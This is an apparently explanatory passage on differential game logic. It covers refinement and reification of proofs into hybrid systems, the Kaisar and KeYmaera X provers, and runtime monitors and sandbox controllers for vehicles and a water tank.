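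The loop rule has the same restriction as ;S. If α is a system, and α refines β after any number of rounds of α, then α∗ refines β∗. Another rule unrolls a loop, treating α∗ as a choice either to stop or to play α and then α∗.

### Rules for differential equations

If Angel controls a differential equation that has a solution formula, she can commit to a duration d. If the domain constraint holds up to time d, the equation is refined by a program that sets the clock to d and x to the solution's value at time d.

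If Demon controls the equation, differential cuts and differential weakening have counterparts as refinements. The equations before and after a cut refine each other, since the added constraint excludes nothing that could have happened. For weakening, a game that keeps only the domain constraint refines the equation:

{x := ∗; x′ := f; ?ψ} ≤ {x′ = f & ψ}

In the game on the left, Demon may move x to any value that satisfies ψ. If Angel can win that game, she can also win against real motion, which reaches only some of those values.

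Differential ghosts add a variable y to the differential equation, which changes y's final value. Refinement must hold for all goals, including goals about y, so the rule lets Angel set y to any number after the original equation to match the value the ghost reached. The refinement holds in only one direction, because the ghost's equation may not be able to reach every number she could choose.

### Game algebra and differential refinement logic

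Bohrer and Platzer combine two earlier theories. One is game algebra, which Valentin Goranko studied in 2003. It consists of equations between discrete games, such as α ∪ β = β ∪ α. These equations are enough to prove every true equivalence between games built from choice, sequence and duality. They hold in all states, so they cannot depend on facts about the current state.

Some familiar laws of programs fail in this algebra. A program that runs α and then chooses between β and γ is equivalent to one that first chooses between α; β and α; γ. This fails for games because moving the choice changes what the players know. If Angel picks x from 0 and 1, Demon then picks y from 0 and 1, and Angel wants x = y, she loses. If Demon has to choose y's branch before she picks x, she wins by copying him. The law does hold when the choice comes before γ, so {α ∪ β}; γ is equivalent to {α; γ} ∪ {β; γ},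 because the players choose first in both games.

The other theory is differential refinement logic (dRL), which Loos and Platzer introduced in 2016 for hybrid systems. In dRL, α ≤ β means that β can reach every state that α can reach, so anything that always holds after β also always holds after α. Demonic refinement in CdGL uses the opposite order, so for systems, α ≤ β in dRL corresponds to β ≤[] α. Unlike game algebra, dRL can use facts about the current state, but it has no second player.

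CdGL's calculus covers both theories, although some dRL rules for loops are unsound for games. Bohrer and Platzer do not prove that it can derive every true refinement, and they expect it to work poorly with ghost variables and with games whose structures are entirely different.

Later work has developed refinement mainly for hybrid systems. Prebet and Platzer gave dRL a finite list of axioms and added its core to the theorem prover KeYmaera X in about 300 lines of code. Their version also compares rates of change at the end of a motion. The equations x′ = 1 and x′ = 2 can reach the same positions, but they end with different values of x′, so neither refines the other. This stricter notion makes refinement decidable for many control loops in which a controller without inner loops alternates with physical motion. One condition is that running the more permissive controller twice, with no motion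 in between, has the same effect as running it once. A controller that reacts only to position and speed meets this condition, unlike one that counts its own runs. Prebet and Platzer left games to future work and warned that some of their axioms would be unsound for games.

A further paper, Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, uses dRL to change a model without repeating its whole safety proof. In one example, a car must not pass position m. The first model assumes that the controller reacts the instant the car reaches the threshold θ = m − v²/(2B), the last point from which it can still stop. That is easy to prove safe but impossible to build. A realistic controller runs at least once every T seconds. Four refinement steps turn the ideal model into the realistic one:

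1. Remove the part of the model in which the car drives beyond the threshold.
2. Add a clock.
3. Allow acceleration only below an earlier threshold, θ − (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).
4. Replace the instant reaction with the time limit T.

The last step is the hardest because it requires a proof that the car stays at or before θ during every round. The new threshold in step 3 is the same stopping-point condition that kept full throttle safe in the driving game.

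The paper also revisits a safety proof for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration. That proof had to replace one formula for safe advisories with another that a computer can check quickly. Because the two formulas are equivalent only under certain assumptions, the safety proof originally had to be transferred by hand, which took over 200 proof commands, compared with 16 using refinement.

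*A Deductive Refinement Calculus for Differential-Algebraic Programs* (Hellwig, Qian and Platzer, 2026) extends refinement to systems described by general constraints on positions and rates instead of an explicit formula for each rate. A typical example is a pendulum on a rigid rod, which fixes its distance from the pivot.

### Reification, move by move

Reification starts from a normal proof of [α]φ and goes through it step by step, writing a piece of the system for each move.

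| Move | What the proof supplies | What the system contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angel picks a number, {x := ∗}ᵈ | A witness f | x := f |
| Angel picks a branch, {α ∪ β}ᵈ | A tag and a proof for that branch | Only that branch |
| Angel passes a test, {?ψ}ᵈ | A proof of ψ | Nothing |
| Angel runs an equation | A duration d and a solution | An assignment of the values at time d |
| Angel runs a loop, {α∗}ᵈ | A metric M that falls to 0 | {?(M > 0); body}∗; ?(M = 0) |
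| Demon picks a number or passes a test | A reply to every legal move | The same move |
| Demon picks a branch | A proof for each branch | Both branches |
| Demon runs a loop | An invariant | The loop, with Angel's moves filled in |
| Demon runs an equation | A solution or an invariant | The equation, or a looser description of the motion |

Every choice left in the output belongs to Demon, so Angel's tests must be removed. A formula [α]φ about a system ignores runs that fail a test. If the system kept Angel's test −B ≤ a ≤ A, a controller that demanded impossible braking would look safe because all of its runs would be ignored. Removing the test loses nothing, since Angel's proof has already shown that she passes it.

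Angel's loops need guards for a related reason. A hybrid system has only one kind of loop, and Demon decides when it stops. The two tests on M take that decision away from him. In the tailgating game where Angel closes the gap at speed 3, the reified loop is

{?(dist > 0); a := 3; {d := 1 ∪ d := −1}; drive}∗; ?(dist ≤ 0),

where "drive" stands for Demon's choice of a driving time between 1 and 2. Demon fails the last test if he stops too early, and he fails the first one if he tries to go on after the gap has closed. Before such a loop runs on a computer, somebody has to deal with the exact comparisons, for example by using a whole number as the metric.

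When a proof splits into two cases, φ or ψ, the system contains {?φ; …} ∪ {?ψ; …}, with the strategy for each case in its own branch. If both conditions hold, Demon chooses the branch. This suits comparisons up to a tolerance, because the proof covers both branches.

The proof handles the branches of each of Demon's choices separately, so the output repeats whatever follows the choice in every branch. Ten two-way choices in a row could therefore produce 1,024 copies of the rest of the game. The distribution law shows that this copying does not change the game.

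Reification has one restriction, on tests, because a CdGL test may contain a whole game. Demon would pass such a test by giving Angel a winning strategy for the inner game, and her proof could then cover that game simply by citing his strategy. Reification would have no witnesses or tags to insert, so it would have to copy the inner game, including its dual operators, into the output.

Bohrer and Platzer therefore restrict reification to what they call the system-test fragment, where tests, domain constraints and assumptions may contain arithmetic and statements [γ]φ about systems γ, but not statements about games. All the driving examples qualify, because their tests are plain inequalities. In the companion report, they say they know of no practical use for tests that contain games.

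### Three guarantees

Let ᾱ be the system that reification builds from a proof of [α]φ under the assumptions Γ. Bohrer and Platzer prove three theorems about it, for games and proofs in the system-test fragment:

- Systemhood: ᾱ contains no dual operators.
- Transfer: Γ proves [ᾱ]φ, so the system has the property that Angel proved for the game.
- Refinement: Γ proves ᾱ ≤ α, so any other property of the system is also one that Angel can achieve in the game.

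Each theorem might look sufficient, but useless constructions can satisfy any two of them.

| Output | Is it a system? | Does it keep the proved property? | Does it refine the game? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The impossible test ?ff | Yes | Yes | No |
| The game itself, unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program in which Demon resets every variable as he likes | Yes | No | Yes |

The test ?ff has no successful runs, so every property vacuously holds after all of them. This includes properties that Angel cannot achieve in the game, so ?ff does not refine the game. In the third row, the only goals guaranteed after Demon's resets are those that hold in every state. Angel achieves such a goal whenever she can finish the game without breaking the rules, so the refinement holds, but the system no longer guarantees the property she wanted.

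Each theorem's proof follows the structure of the original CdGL proof. Systemhood is immediate. For transfer, Bohrer and Platzer reuse the pieces of the original proof, and for refinement, they apply the matching refinement rule at each step.

Together, the theorems recover a safe form of axiom K. Suppose a proof gives Angel a winning strategy for φ, and the system reified from that proof also satisfies ψ. The system has no strategy left to choose, so it satisfies φ and ψ together, and by refinement Angel can achieve both in the original game. An engineer can thus prove that a car never passes its goal, reify the proof, and look for further properties of that strategy.

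For loops that Angel controls, transfer guarantees less than it appears to, because it covers only completed runs. The tailgating system ends with the test dist ≤ 0, so every completed run satisfies dist ≤ 0 whether or not Angel makes progress. If her speed never closed the gap, no run would pass the last test and transfer would hold trivially. The refinement theorem rules this out because Angel could not win the original game by looping forever. A tool given only the system and its safety property would not detect that no run could complete.

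### The push-pull cart

Bohrer and Platzer illustrate reification with a cart on a track from position p to position q. In each round, Demon pushes or pulls from the left by setting L to −1 or 1. Angel then does the same from the right with R. The cart moves at speed L + R for as long as Demon likes, within the track:

PP = {{L := −1 ∪ L := 1}; {R := −1 ∪ R := 1}ᵈ; {x′ = L + R & p ≤ x ≤ q}}∗

Demon also decides how many rounds they play. Angel wants the cart to end where it started, at x₀. The theorem is [PP] x = x₀, assuming that x = x₀ at the start and that x₀ lies on the track.

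Her strategy is to mirror Demon. She sees L and sets R to −L, so the speed is always 0. As a proof, this strategy has four parts:

1. The invariant x = x₀ handles Demon's loop, which stays in the system.
2. A pair of proofs handles his choice of L, so the system has two branches.
3. Each proof carries a tag for R. If L is −1, the tag selects R := 1, and if L is 1, it selects R := −1. The system contains only the selected assignments.
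4. The solution of the equation is the constant function x₀, which proves the goal for any duration. The equation stays as it is, once in each branch.

The result is

{ {L := −1; R := 1; x′ = L + R & p ≤ x ≤ q} ∪ {L := 1; R := −1; x′ = L + R & p ≤ x ≤ q} }∗

This system has no dual operator, and x never changes in it. The proof that it refines PP starts with Angel's move. The assignments R := 1 and R := −1 each refine her choice between −1 and 1, because each commits her to one branch. The rule ;S places L's assignment before this move and the equation after it. The distribution law then merges the two branches into the body of PP, and the loop rule extends the refinement to any number of rounds.

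Angel has more freedom in Bohrer and Platzer's slides, where she can pick any speed from −1 to 1. Her moves become {R := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ R ≤ 1)}ᵈ, and the mirroring proof supplies the witnesses 1 and −1. The reified system contains the same two assignments as before, but not her test.

A third version shows what happens when Angel controls the motion. Suppose she always pushes with R = 2, may choose how long the cart rolls, and wants to reach the right end of the track. The cart moves right at speed L + 2, which is at least 1. If it starts at 0 and the track ends at 6, she needs 6 time units when L is −1 and 2 when L is 1. Leaving out the rates of change, the reified system is

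{L := −1; R := 2; t := 6; x := 6} ∪ {L := 1; R := 2; t := 2; x := 6}

The system no longer contains the differential equation. The cart jumps directly to its final position, although a real cart would still have to pass through the positions in between. The system records the final position and the time at which the cart reaches it.

### Relaxing the physics to an invariant

No real vehicle follows a differential equation exactly, so a safety theorem about a system that retains the equation does not strictly apply to any physical vehicle. Reification can avoid this problem when the proof uses an invariant instead of a solution. A cut followed by weakening then replaces the equation with an arbitrary change that respects the invariant.

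For the mirroring cart, the motion becomes x := ∗; x′ := L + R; ?(x = x₀). Demon may now move the cart in any way, as long as it ends up at x₀. This test is still hard to check on a real cart, because a sensor with finite precision cannot confirm an exact equality. Bohrer and Platzer therefore recommend inequalities. If Angel proves only that the cart stays within 1 cm of x₀, the test becomes |x − x₀| ≤ 0.01, and the system also covers a cart that drifts slightly.

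The driving game gains more from this technique. Let S be the point where the car could stop after a full round at acceleration A, and let ε be a tolerance for comparing S with the goal g. Consider the strategy of using full throttle when S is safely before the goal and full brakes otherwise. Reifying its safety proof gives a loop with the following body, again without the rates of change:

1. {?(S < g); a := A} ∪ {?(S > g − ε); a := −B}
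2. t := ∗; x := ∗; v := ∗
3. ?(0 ≤ t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ g)

The first line is the controller, shown before the distribution law copies the other two lines into each branch. With g = 100 and ε = 1, a car with S = 99.5 may take either branch, and both are safe. The state x = 80, v = 10 from the earlier example has S = 100.375, so the car must brake.

The other two lines replace the equations of motion, x′ = v, v′ = a. A headwind or a slight slope makes the real car deviate from these equations, but the safety theorem still applies if, at the end of each round, the car can still stop before the goal. A program can check that condition from the measured position and speed. Bohrer and Platzer credit this kind of relaxation for much of the power of ModelPlex, a tool that generates runtime monitors from dL proofs.

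But relaxation discards information. The system above would also allow the car to stand still forever or jump forward 10 metres, so it does not guarantee that the car ever arrives. How much information is lost depends on the proof. A proof that cuts in more facts about the motion produces a stricter system, which supports more theorems but rejects more real behaviour.

### Games remain more expressive

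Reification turns every won game in its fragment into a hybrid system with the same property. This seems to conflict with Platzer's theorem that dGL is more expressive than dL, so some properties of hybrid games have no equivalent formula about hybrid systems.

The two results concern different translations. Expressing a game in dL would require a formula about systems that is true in exactly the states from which Angel can win. Reification translates a proof, and its output covers only the states in which that proof's assumptions hold. For example, the strategy of never moving yields a safe system for a car that starts at rest. That system gives no information about a car that starts at 10 metres per second, although Angel can often win from there too. Bohrer and Platzer say that the gap between games and systems closes only once somebody knows a winning strategy.

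The gap also depends on the use of real numbers. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2025), in *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games*, prove that it disappears when the players may choose only rational values, including rational durations. Every formula about such games has an equivalent dL formula, which can be found without a winning strategy. One relevant difference is that rational play has only countably many possible histories, so the digits of a single real number can store a complete table of Angel's replies. When Demon may pick any real number, a countable table cannot list a reply to every history.

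## Kaisar and KeYmaera X: writing and checking the proofs

The car in the driving game overshot its goal because the proof relied on an arithmetic fact that no software had checked. Two tools from the same research group check proofs about hybrid games. KeYmaera X covers the classical logics dL and dGL, so its proofs can show that a strategy exists without supplying one. Kaisar is the first proof language and checker for CdGL, and a Kaisar proof contains the strategy as a program.

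### How KeYmaera X implements dGL

A theorem prover can accept false statements if the code that applies its rules has a bug. Much of that code usually deals with axiom schemas, patterns that each stand for infinitely many formulas. The prover has to recognise every valid instance of a pattern and reject everything else.

KeYmaera X stores each axiom as one concrete formula with placeholder symbols, such as ⟨a ∪ b⟩p ↔ ⟨a⟩p ∨ ⟨b⟩p, instead of as a schema. A single algorithm, uniform substitution, replaces the placeholders with actual games and formulas. In *Uniform Substitution for Differential Game Logic*, Platzer (2018) extended this method from hybrid systems to games and proved it sound.

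The algorithm must not introduce a variable where the surrounding game changes it. For example, [x := x + 1]q ↔ q is valid if q stands for a fact that doesn't depend on x. Replacing q with y = 0 keeps the formula valid, but replacing it with x = 0 gives a formula that is false when x is 0. The 2018 algorithm repeats its checks at every operator. The algorithm in Platzer (2019), *Uniform Substitution At One Fell Swoop*, instead collects the forbidden variables along the way and checks them only where a replacement happens, so the work grows linearly with the size of the output.

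According to Platzer, uniform substitution reduced the code on which soundness depends from 66,000 lines to 1,700. KeYmaera X's home page now lists 2,000. Extending this core from systems to games took about 10 lines. Adding games to the older prover KeYmaera had taken months, but Platzer warns that the comparison is not quite fair because the two provers implement markedly different kinds of games.

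Code outside the KeYmaera X core can use any method to search for proofs, because the core checks every step. Users write proofs in a language called Bellerophon or build them in a web interface. KeYmaera X uses Mathematica or Z3 for real arithmetic, so users also have to trust those programs.

Researchers have also checked parts of the theory by machine. WPI's *KeYmaera X Verification* describes soundness proofs for dL in the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq, and a verified checker that has rechecked safety proofs exported from KeYmaera X. LS-Lab's *Verification of KeYmaeraX's core in Coq* includes uniform substitution for dL. None of this work covers CdGL.

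### From a strategy to a theorem

Kaisar began as a language for dL. Bohrer and Platzer implemented that version inside KeYmaera X and used it on a parachute and a ground robot (*Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics*, 2019). The 2021 version is a standalone language for CdGL. According to WPI's *Kaisar Structured Proof Language*, the project is modeled on Isar, a readable proof language for Isabelle.

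A user of the 2021 version works in four steps:

1. Write Angel's strategy as a program. Her moves are assignments, `switch` statements and `for` loops, and Demon's choices stay open.
2. Add assumptions, marked `?`, and assertions, marked `!`. Demon loses if an assumption fails, and Angel has to prove every assertion. Loop invariants are assertions too.
3. Let Kaisar try to prove the assertions. Where it fails, choose a proof method and the relevant facts, or write a proof term by hand.
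4. Ask which theorem the proof establishes, or state a theorem and ask whether the proof establishes it.

In the last step, the command `conclusion` constructs a game in which Angel must follow her strategy and Demon keeps all his options. It then prints the corresponding CdGL formula, so a beginner can use Kaisar without knowing how to write one.

The printed theorem describes one strategy, but an engineer may want a theorem about the original game. The `proves` command takes such a theorem and checks by refinement that the strategy plays the game in that theorem.

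This check follows the structure of the game and the proof and allows simple differences, such as those covered by the distribution law. Since refinement is undecidable in general, Bohrer and Platzer chose a check that always finishes but may reject a valid refinement. When the check fails, Kaisar reports where and why.

The comparison sometimes needs hints, because a proof contains lemmas that are not moves in the game. The user marks these lemmas as ghosts, and the checker ignores them when it compares the games. An inverse ghost marks a part of the game that the proof does not use. For example, if an object circles in two dimensions while rising in a third, a proof about its height can ignore the circling. Kaisar also stops the rest of a strategy from reading a ghost variable, because the variable would have no value once the ghost was removed.

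Bohrer and Platzer argue that Kaisar can express CdGL proofs in general, except those that use a few advanced rules such as differential variants. They rely on the reification theorems, which divide any proof in the system-test fragment into a proof about a hybrid system and a refinement.

### Arithmetic, trust and maintenance

Kaisar also uses Mathematica for arithmetic, but Mathematica's arithmetic is classical, so it would accept "x = 0 or x ≠ 0", the statement behind the zero game. Kaisar therefore checks the form of a goal before sending it to Mathematica.

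The goal must be a hereditary Harrop formula, which means that "or" and "there is" appear only in assumptions. Classical and constructive truth agree for such formulas. For example, "if x = 0 or x = 1, then x ≥ 0" qualifies because the "or" is in the assumption. To prove "x = 0 or x ≠ 0", Angel would have to determine which case holds, so automatic or manual proof steps must break down goals like this until only hereditary Harrop formulas remain.

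The same concern applies to Angel's choices. Kaisar requires the cases of a `switch` to cover every state constructively, so it accepts the pair x ≥ y and x ≤ y + δ for δ > 0 but rejects the pair x ≥ y and x < y. Loops end with a similar margin, so if Angel repeats a loop while x ≤ 11, the proof can establish only that x ≥ 11 − δ afterwards.

Kaisar is part of the KeYmaera X code base. The prover's documentation page *package kaisar* lists separate components for numbering variables, checking proofs and checking refinements. Another page, *object ProofChecker*, describes a different checker for low-level CdGL proof terms. This checker returns the proved formula rather than a proof certificate from KeYmaera X's core. The core implements classical logic, so its certificates would not guarantee a computable strategy.

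Kaisar's users therefore appear to rely on more code than KeYmaera X's users. They have to trust Kaisar's own checkers, Mathematica, and the handwritten soundness proof of CdGL. They must also make sure their formulas never divide by zero.

KeYmaera X still receives updates. According to its news page, version 5.1.0 dates from June 2024, and LS-Lab (2025) released version 5.1.2 in July 2025. That release fixed two bugs, one of which prevented the prover from automatically finding recent versions of Mathematica. The release notes do not mention Kaisar, so they do not show whether anyone still maintains it. Work on the classical side also continues. Prebet and Platzer keep their refinement logic in a separate branch of the code. KIT, where Platzer's group works, announced a 2025 paper on safety monitors extracted from KeYmaera X proofs.

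### Labels for past and future states

Whenever a variable changes, the CdGL calculus renames its old value in every assumption, which is tedious and easy to get wrong by hand. Kaisar does this renaming automatically using static single assignment, a technique from compilers.

Each time x changes, Kaisar creates a new numbered version of it. If x₀ is the starting value, the assignment x := x + 3 produces x₁ = x₀ + 3. x₀ never changes, so a fact about it remains true for the rest of the proof. A user can name that fact and cite it later, and the fact will still refer to the old value.

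If Demon chooses between two branches that use the same name for different facts, the name afterwards refers to the disjunction of those facts. One argument about the motion that follows can therefore cover several control decisions.

Labels let the user refer to these versions without seeing the numbers. After placing the label `init` at the start of a drive, the user can write `x - x@init` for the distance covered. Bellerophon has a more limited feature that gives an expression's value at the start of the program under proof.

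A label can also refer to a later state. Suppose a program adds 1 to x and then 2, and the label `final` follows. If `x@final` appears before both assignments, Kaisar can work backwards through them and replace it with x + 3. It reports an error if two future values depend on each other.

Labels can take arguments because Demon's choices make the future uncertain. If the label `ode(t)` marks the state after a drive of duration t, then `safe()@ode(T)` means that the car would be safe after a drive of the maximum duration, T. Kaisar solves the equations of motion and fills in the car's position and speed at time T. If it can't solve them, the label also takes position and speed as arguments.

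A proof contains only finitely many numbered versions of each variable, but a loop may run for any number of rounds, so after a loop the proof can't refer to the variable's value from every round.

### A proof for an untrusted controller

Labels are especially useful for a sandbox controller, which lets an untrusted program propose actions and replaces any that might be unsafe. Bohrer and Platzer give a short Kaisar proof for a car that must not pass a goal. In the notation of the driving game, it works as follows:

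1. Define "safe" as the invariant from the driving game, v ≥ 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ g.
2. Assume that A, B and T are positive and that the car starts out safe.
3. In every round, let Demon propose any acceleration c, since Angel does not know how the untrusted program chooses it.
4. If the car would be safe after driving at c for time T, use c. Otherwise brake at B.
5. Assert that the chosen acceleration leads to a safe state. For braking, the proof examines time T or the moment when the car stops, whichever comes first.
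6. Let Demon drive for at most T time units, without rolling backwards.
7. Assert that the car is safe again.

The last assertion is the loop invariant, and an arithmetic argument proves it for every duration Demon could have chosen. For the earlier car at x = 80 with v = 10, Angel would brake if the untrusted program proposed c = 2 and would accept c = 1. When the compared values are too close for her to determine which is larger, she may brake even if the proposal is safe.

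The definition of "safe" needs the condition v ≥ 0. Without it, the sandbox would accept the move that made the car overshoot earlier, an acceleration of about −0.7 at x = 99.99 with v = 0.18. The sandbox rejects that move because the car's predicted speed at time T is negative.

Bohrer and Platzer's simpler example of a controller that predicts its own future omits that condition. As printed, its final assertion is false in the state just described, so a sound checker should reject it. They report testing Kaisar on all the examples in their paper, so the file they tested may differ from the printed version. The printed sandbox has a smaller gap. It defines the physical limits −B ≤ c ≤ A but never tests them, so it could approve an acceleration the car cannot produce.

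Another example is a proof that a vehicle reaches its goal without passing it. Angel sets the speed directly, and in each round she picks (g − x)/T, which would take the vehicle exactly to the goal if Demon let the round last the full time T. Demon must let it last at least T/2, so the vehicle covers at least half the remaining distance.

The loop stops once the vehicle is close enough to the goal, as set by a tolerance ε. The proof shows that the loop ends by using progress of at least ε/2 per round, and that the vehicle finishes within 2ε of the goal. With 100 metres to go and ε = 1, this gives a limit of about 200 rounds, although repeated halving gets the vehicle within a metre in at most seven.

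As in the earlier reach-avoid game, Angel has to prove x ≤ g before Demon promises that the round lasted at least T/2. But here Demon can always let the vehicle drive that long, so this game does not have the earlier one's trivial solution.

### Comparing Kaisar with Bellerophon

Bohrer and Platzer translated three driving proofs from Bellerophon into Kaisar. The simplest came from VeriPhy, and the other two concerned robots moving in two dimensions. They then extended the VeriPhy model in four stages and wrote every stage in both languages.

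| Model | What it covers | Lines in Bellerophon | Lines in Kaisar | New lines compared with the previous stage (Bellerophon / Kaisar) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLDI-DC | Driving in one dimension, with Demon choosing the speed | 15 | 7 | – |
| PLDI-AS | Adds a sandbox controlled by Angel | 42 | 10 | 33 / 4 |
| PLDI-TAC | Gives Angel a loop with a time limit | 39 | 9 | 20 / 2 |
| PLDI-RA | Proves a reach-avoid property | 28 | 15 | 18 / 13 |
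| PLDI-RAD | Lets Demon disturb the motion | 29 | 16 | 2 / 5 |
| IJRR | Curved motion with inexact sensing and actuation | 88 | 62 | – |
| RA-L | Following waypoints and speed limits on curved paths | 294 | 491 | – |

Kaisar's files are shorter in six of the seven cases, partly because they combine the model and the proof. In PLDI-TAC, Kaisar proved every assertion automatically. The Bellerophon version needed a handwritten measure of progress for Angel's loop, several differential cuts, and instructions to hide irrelevant facts.

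RA-L is the exception, and it is large enough to make Kaisar's total higher than Bellerophon's, at 610 lines against 535. Kaisar had to repeat parts of a proof about the motion that Bellerophon can share among several cases. Bohrer and Platzer planned to fix this by allowing `switch` statements inside domain constraints. The comparison also favours Bellerophon slightly, because they counted its proof steps in RA-L instead of its lines, which would have come to at least 340.

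The number of new lines roughly measures maintenance work. Adding a sandbox changed far more of the Bellerophon file, because a mostly automatic proof became a manual one with several branches. But adding disturbances changed fewer lines in Bellerophon than in Kaisar.

Bellerophon proofs often refer to facts by their position in a list, which shifts when somebody edits the model. Kaisar proofs refer to facts by name, which is more stable but can take more space. In IJRR, the Kaisar proof uses 12 lines to select assumptions, while the Bellerophon proof uses 3 to hide them.

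Bohrer and Platzer call all these counts incomplete proxies for readability and maintainability. Short code does not always mean productive work, and experts' proofs may differ in length from typical users'. Kaisar's designers also wrote both versions of the four extended models and did not measure how long the work took. The results show that Kaisar can express these proofs, often briefly, but not that an engineer would finish them sooner.

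### How much work a proof takes

A serious practical objection to the method is that its proofs must be written by hand. Bohrer and Platzer acknowledge that writing and revising a proof can take longer than writing the first, faulty version of a controller and its model.

They reply that the underlying problem is undecidable, so every method has limitations. SpaceEx, an automatic tool, can handle over 100 variables, but it requires nearly linear equations and approximates the sets of possible states. Flow\* accepts nonlinear equations but covers only a limited period of time. Proofs in dL and CdGL can cover nonlinear motion for an unlimited time, and can show both that a vehicle stays safe and that it arrives, but a person has to supply the main ideas, such as the invariants.

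Kaisar still requires expertise, but Bohrer and Platzer designed it to make that expertise easier to acquire by letting users start with ordinary programs and leave games until the end. This is a good reason to write a proof when no automatic tool can handle the system, but large proofs still take a lot of work. The RA-L proof has 138 lines that select assumptions by hand, and its authors could not tell how many were necessary.

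Automation is more advanced for the classical logics. Pegasus, a program that searches for invariants of differential equations, works with KeYmaera X, but Kaisar had no comparable search in 2021. Refinement can reduce the work of revising a model, as Prebet and Platzer showed with the aircraft collision avoidance proof. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to automate proofs and synthesis.

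A small trusted core makes such help safer to use because it checks each step the same way, whether a person, a search program or a language model proposed it. But a valid proof can still be about the wrong game, and a sound checker would accept the trivial strategy in the first driving game.

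## From strategy to running code: monitors, fallback controllers and verified compilation

A CdGL proof is about a game with exact rules, which a real car follows only approximately. The split between the two players suggests how to build a working system. Angel's part of the proof becomes code, because her moves are decisions that a computer can make. Demon's part becomes runtime checks, because a program can't force the environment to obey the rules but can often detect when it has broken one, for example by using a clock to check whether more than T time units have passed since the last control decision.

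Demon loses the game as soon as he breaks a rule, but when a rule is broken on the road, the proof no longer applies and the car may crash. The system therefore needs a plan for when a check fails.

Engineers also rarely want to run Angel's program on its own, because a strategy that is easy to prove, such as alternating between full throttle and full brakes, makes for an unpleasant ride. They usually use a sandbox like the one in the Kaisar example. A monitor checks an untrusted main controller's proposals against the proved model, and a proved fallback controller replaces any that the monitor rejects. The idea comes from Simplex, a 1990s design for upgrading control software safely. The tools that build sandboxes for real machines were developed around dL, so they take hybrid systems as input, and a game has to be reified first.

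### Could the model have made this move?

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to derive monitors from a proved dL model. Their running example is a water tank that holds at most m litres. At least once every T seconds, a controller measures the level x and picks a flow f, and the level then changes at rate f:

tank = {f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T); t := 0; {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}}∗

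The test limits the inflow so that the tank cannot overflow before the controller runs again. A dL proof shows that 0 ≤ x ≤ m after any number of rounds.

An obvious monitor would check 0 ≤ x ≤ m, but it would raise the alarm only after the tank had overflowed. Checking the invariant from the proof is no better, because here the invariant is the same condition. Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether the system still behaves like the model. They write x for a value measured at one moment and x⁺ for the value at the next, and pose the question as a formula:

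⟨tank⟩(f = f⁺ ∧ x = x⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

One player makes all the choices in a hybrid system, so this formula means that some run of the model leads from the first measurements to the second.

Evaluating the formula directly would mean searching through the runs of a loop with a differential equation inside it, several times a second. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it in advance:

1. Drop the loop. If a single round explains the measurements, so does the loop.
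2. Turn the controller's choice into the condition "there is an f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T".
3. Replace the differential equation with its solution. There must be a duration r after which the level is x + fr, and the domain constraint must hold the whole time.
4. Fill in the measured values. The flow has to be f⁺ and the duration has to be t⁺, so nothing is left to search for.
5. Simplify the domain constraint. The level changes at a constant rate, so it never drops below zero if it is nonnegative at both ends.

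Only arithmetic remains:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, T is 0.2 seconds and the level is 9.9 litres. The controller may pick a flow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If it picks 0.4, the level 0.2 seconds later should be 9.98. A reading of 9.95 would violate the second condition, so either the sensor is wrong or the model doesn't match how the water is flowing.

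The method uses KeYmaera X to attempt a proof of a formula that is false for some pairs of measurements, so the proof can't be completed. The conditions left unproved are the ones a program has to check at runtime. Each proof step replaces the formula with an equivalent or stronger one, so for every pair that passes the check, the model has a run from the first measurement to the second. If all pairs since the start have passed, these runs join into a single run of the model, which the safety theorem covers.

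Such conditions are easy to get wrong when derived by hand. For example, the tank program contains t := 0, but the correct condition is 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T rather than t⁺ = 0, because the clock keeps running after the assignment. Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always find the monitor if the model has no loops inside its main loop and its differential equations have solution formulas. They tried the method on the tank and four earlier models of cruise control, speed limits, European train control and a ground robot. The computationally demanding reasoning happens before the system runs. At runtime, a program only has to evaluate the finished formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

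### Controller monitors and plant monitors

The tank's monitor checks each round after it is complete, but a fallback is useful only if part of the check happens before then.

A controller monitor runs after the main controller makes a decision and before the machine carries it out. Its formula leaves out the motion and checks whether the model's controller could have made the same decision, and whether the domain constraint holds, as it must for the motion to begin. If either check fails, the fallback controller replaces the decision.

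Engineers call the physical part of a system the plant. A plant monitor runs after the motion and checks whether the new measurements fit the model's physics. It can report a violation but can't undo one.

For the car in the driving game, the controller monitor is the stopping-point condition from the safety proof. In the earlier state x = 80 and v = 10, with the goal at 100 metres, a proposed acceleration of 2 would put the stopping point at 100.375, so the monitor rejects it and the fallback controller brakes. The monitor accepts a proposed acceleration of 1, which would put the stopping point at about 98.9.

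The safety theorem for a hybrid system covers every action the model allows, so the monitor only has to check that the main controller's proposed action is one of them, regardless of how the controller chose it.

The plant monitor leaves more choice about how strict to be. Suppose the car accelerates at 1 for half a second on a slight downhill slope, and the sensors then read 85.2 metres and a speed of 10.7. An exact monitor would raise an alarm, because the equations predict 85.125 and 10.5. Yet the car is still safe, because it could stop at about 99.5 metres. A looser monitor uses the relaxed physics from the reified driving game, so it checks only the time limit, the direction of travel and whether the car can still stop by the goal.

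### From a proved model to machine code

ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers, which a processor cannot evaluate exactly. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents an automatic pipeline that turns these formulas into machine code, with a proof for each stage.

The first stage takes a dL model and its safety proof. Their example is a slow robot in a corridor, at distance d from the nearest obstacle, that can set its speed v directly:

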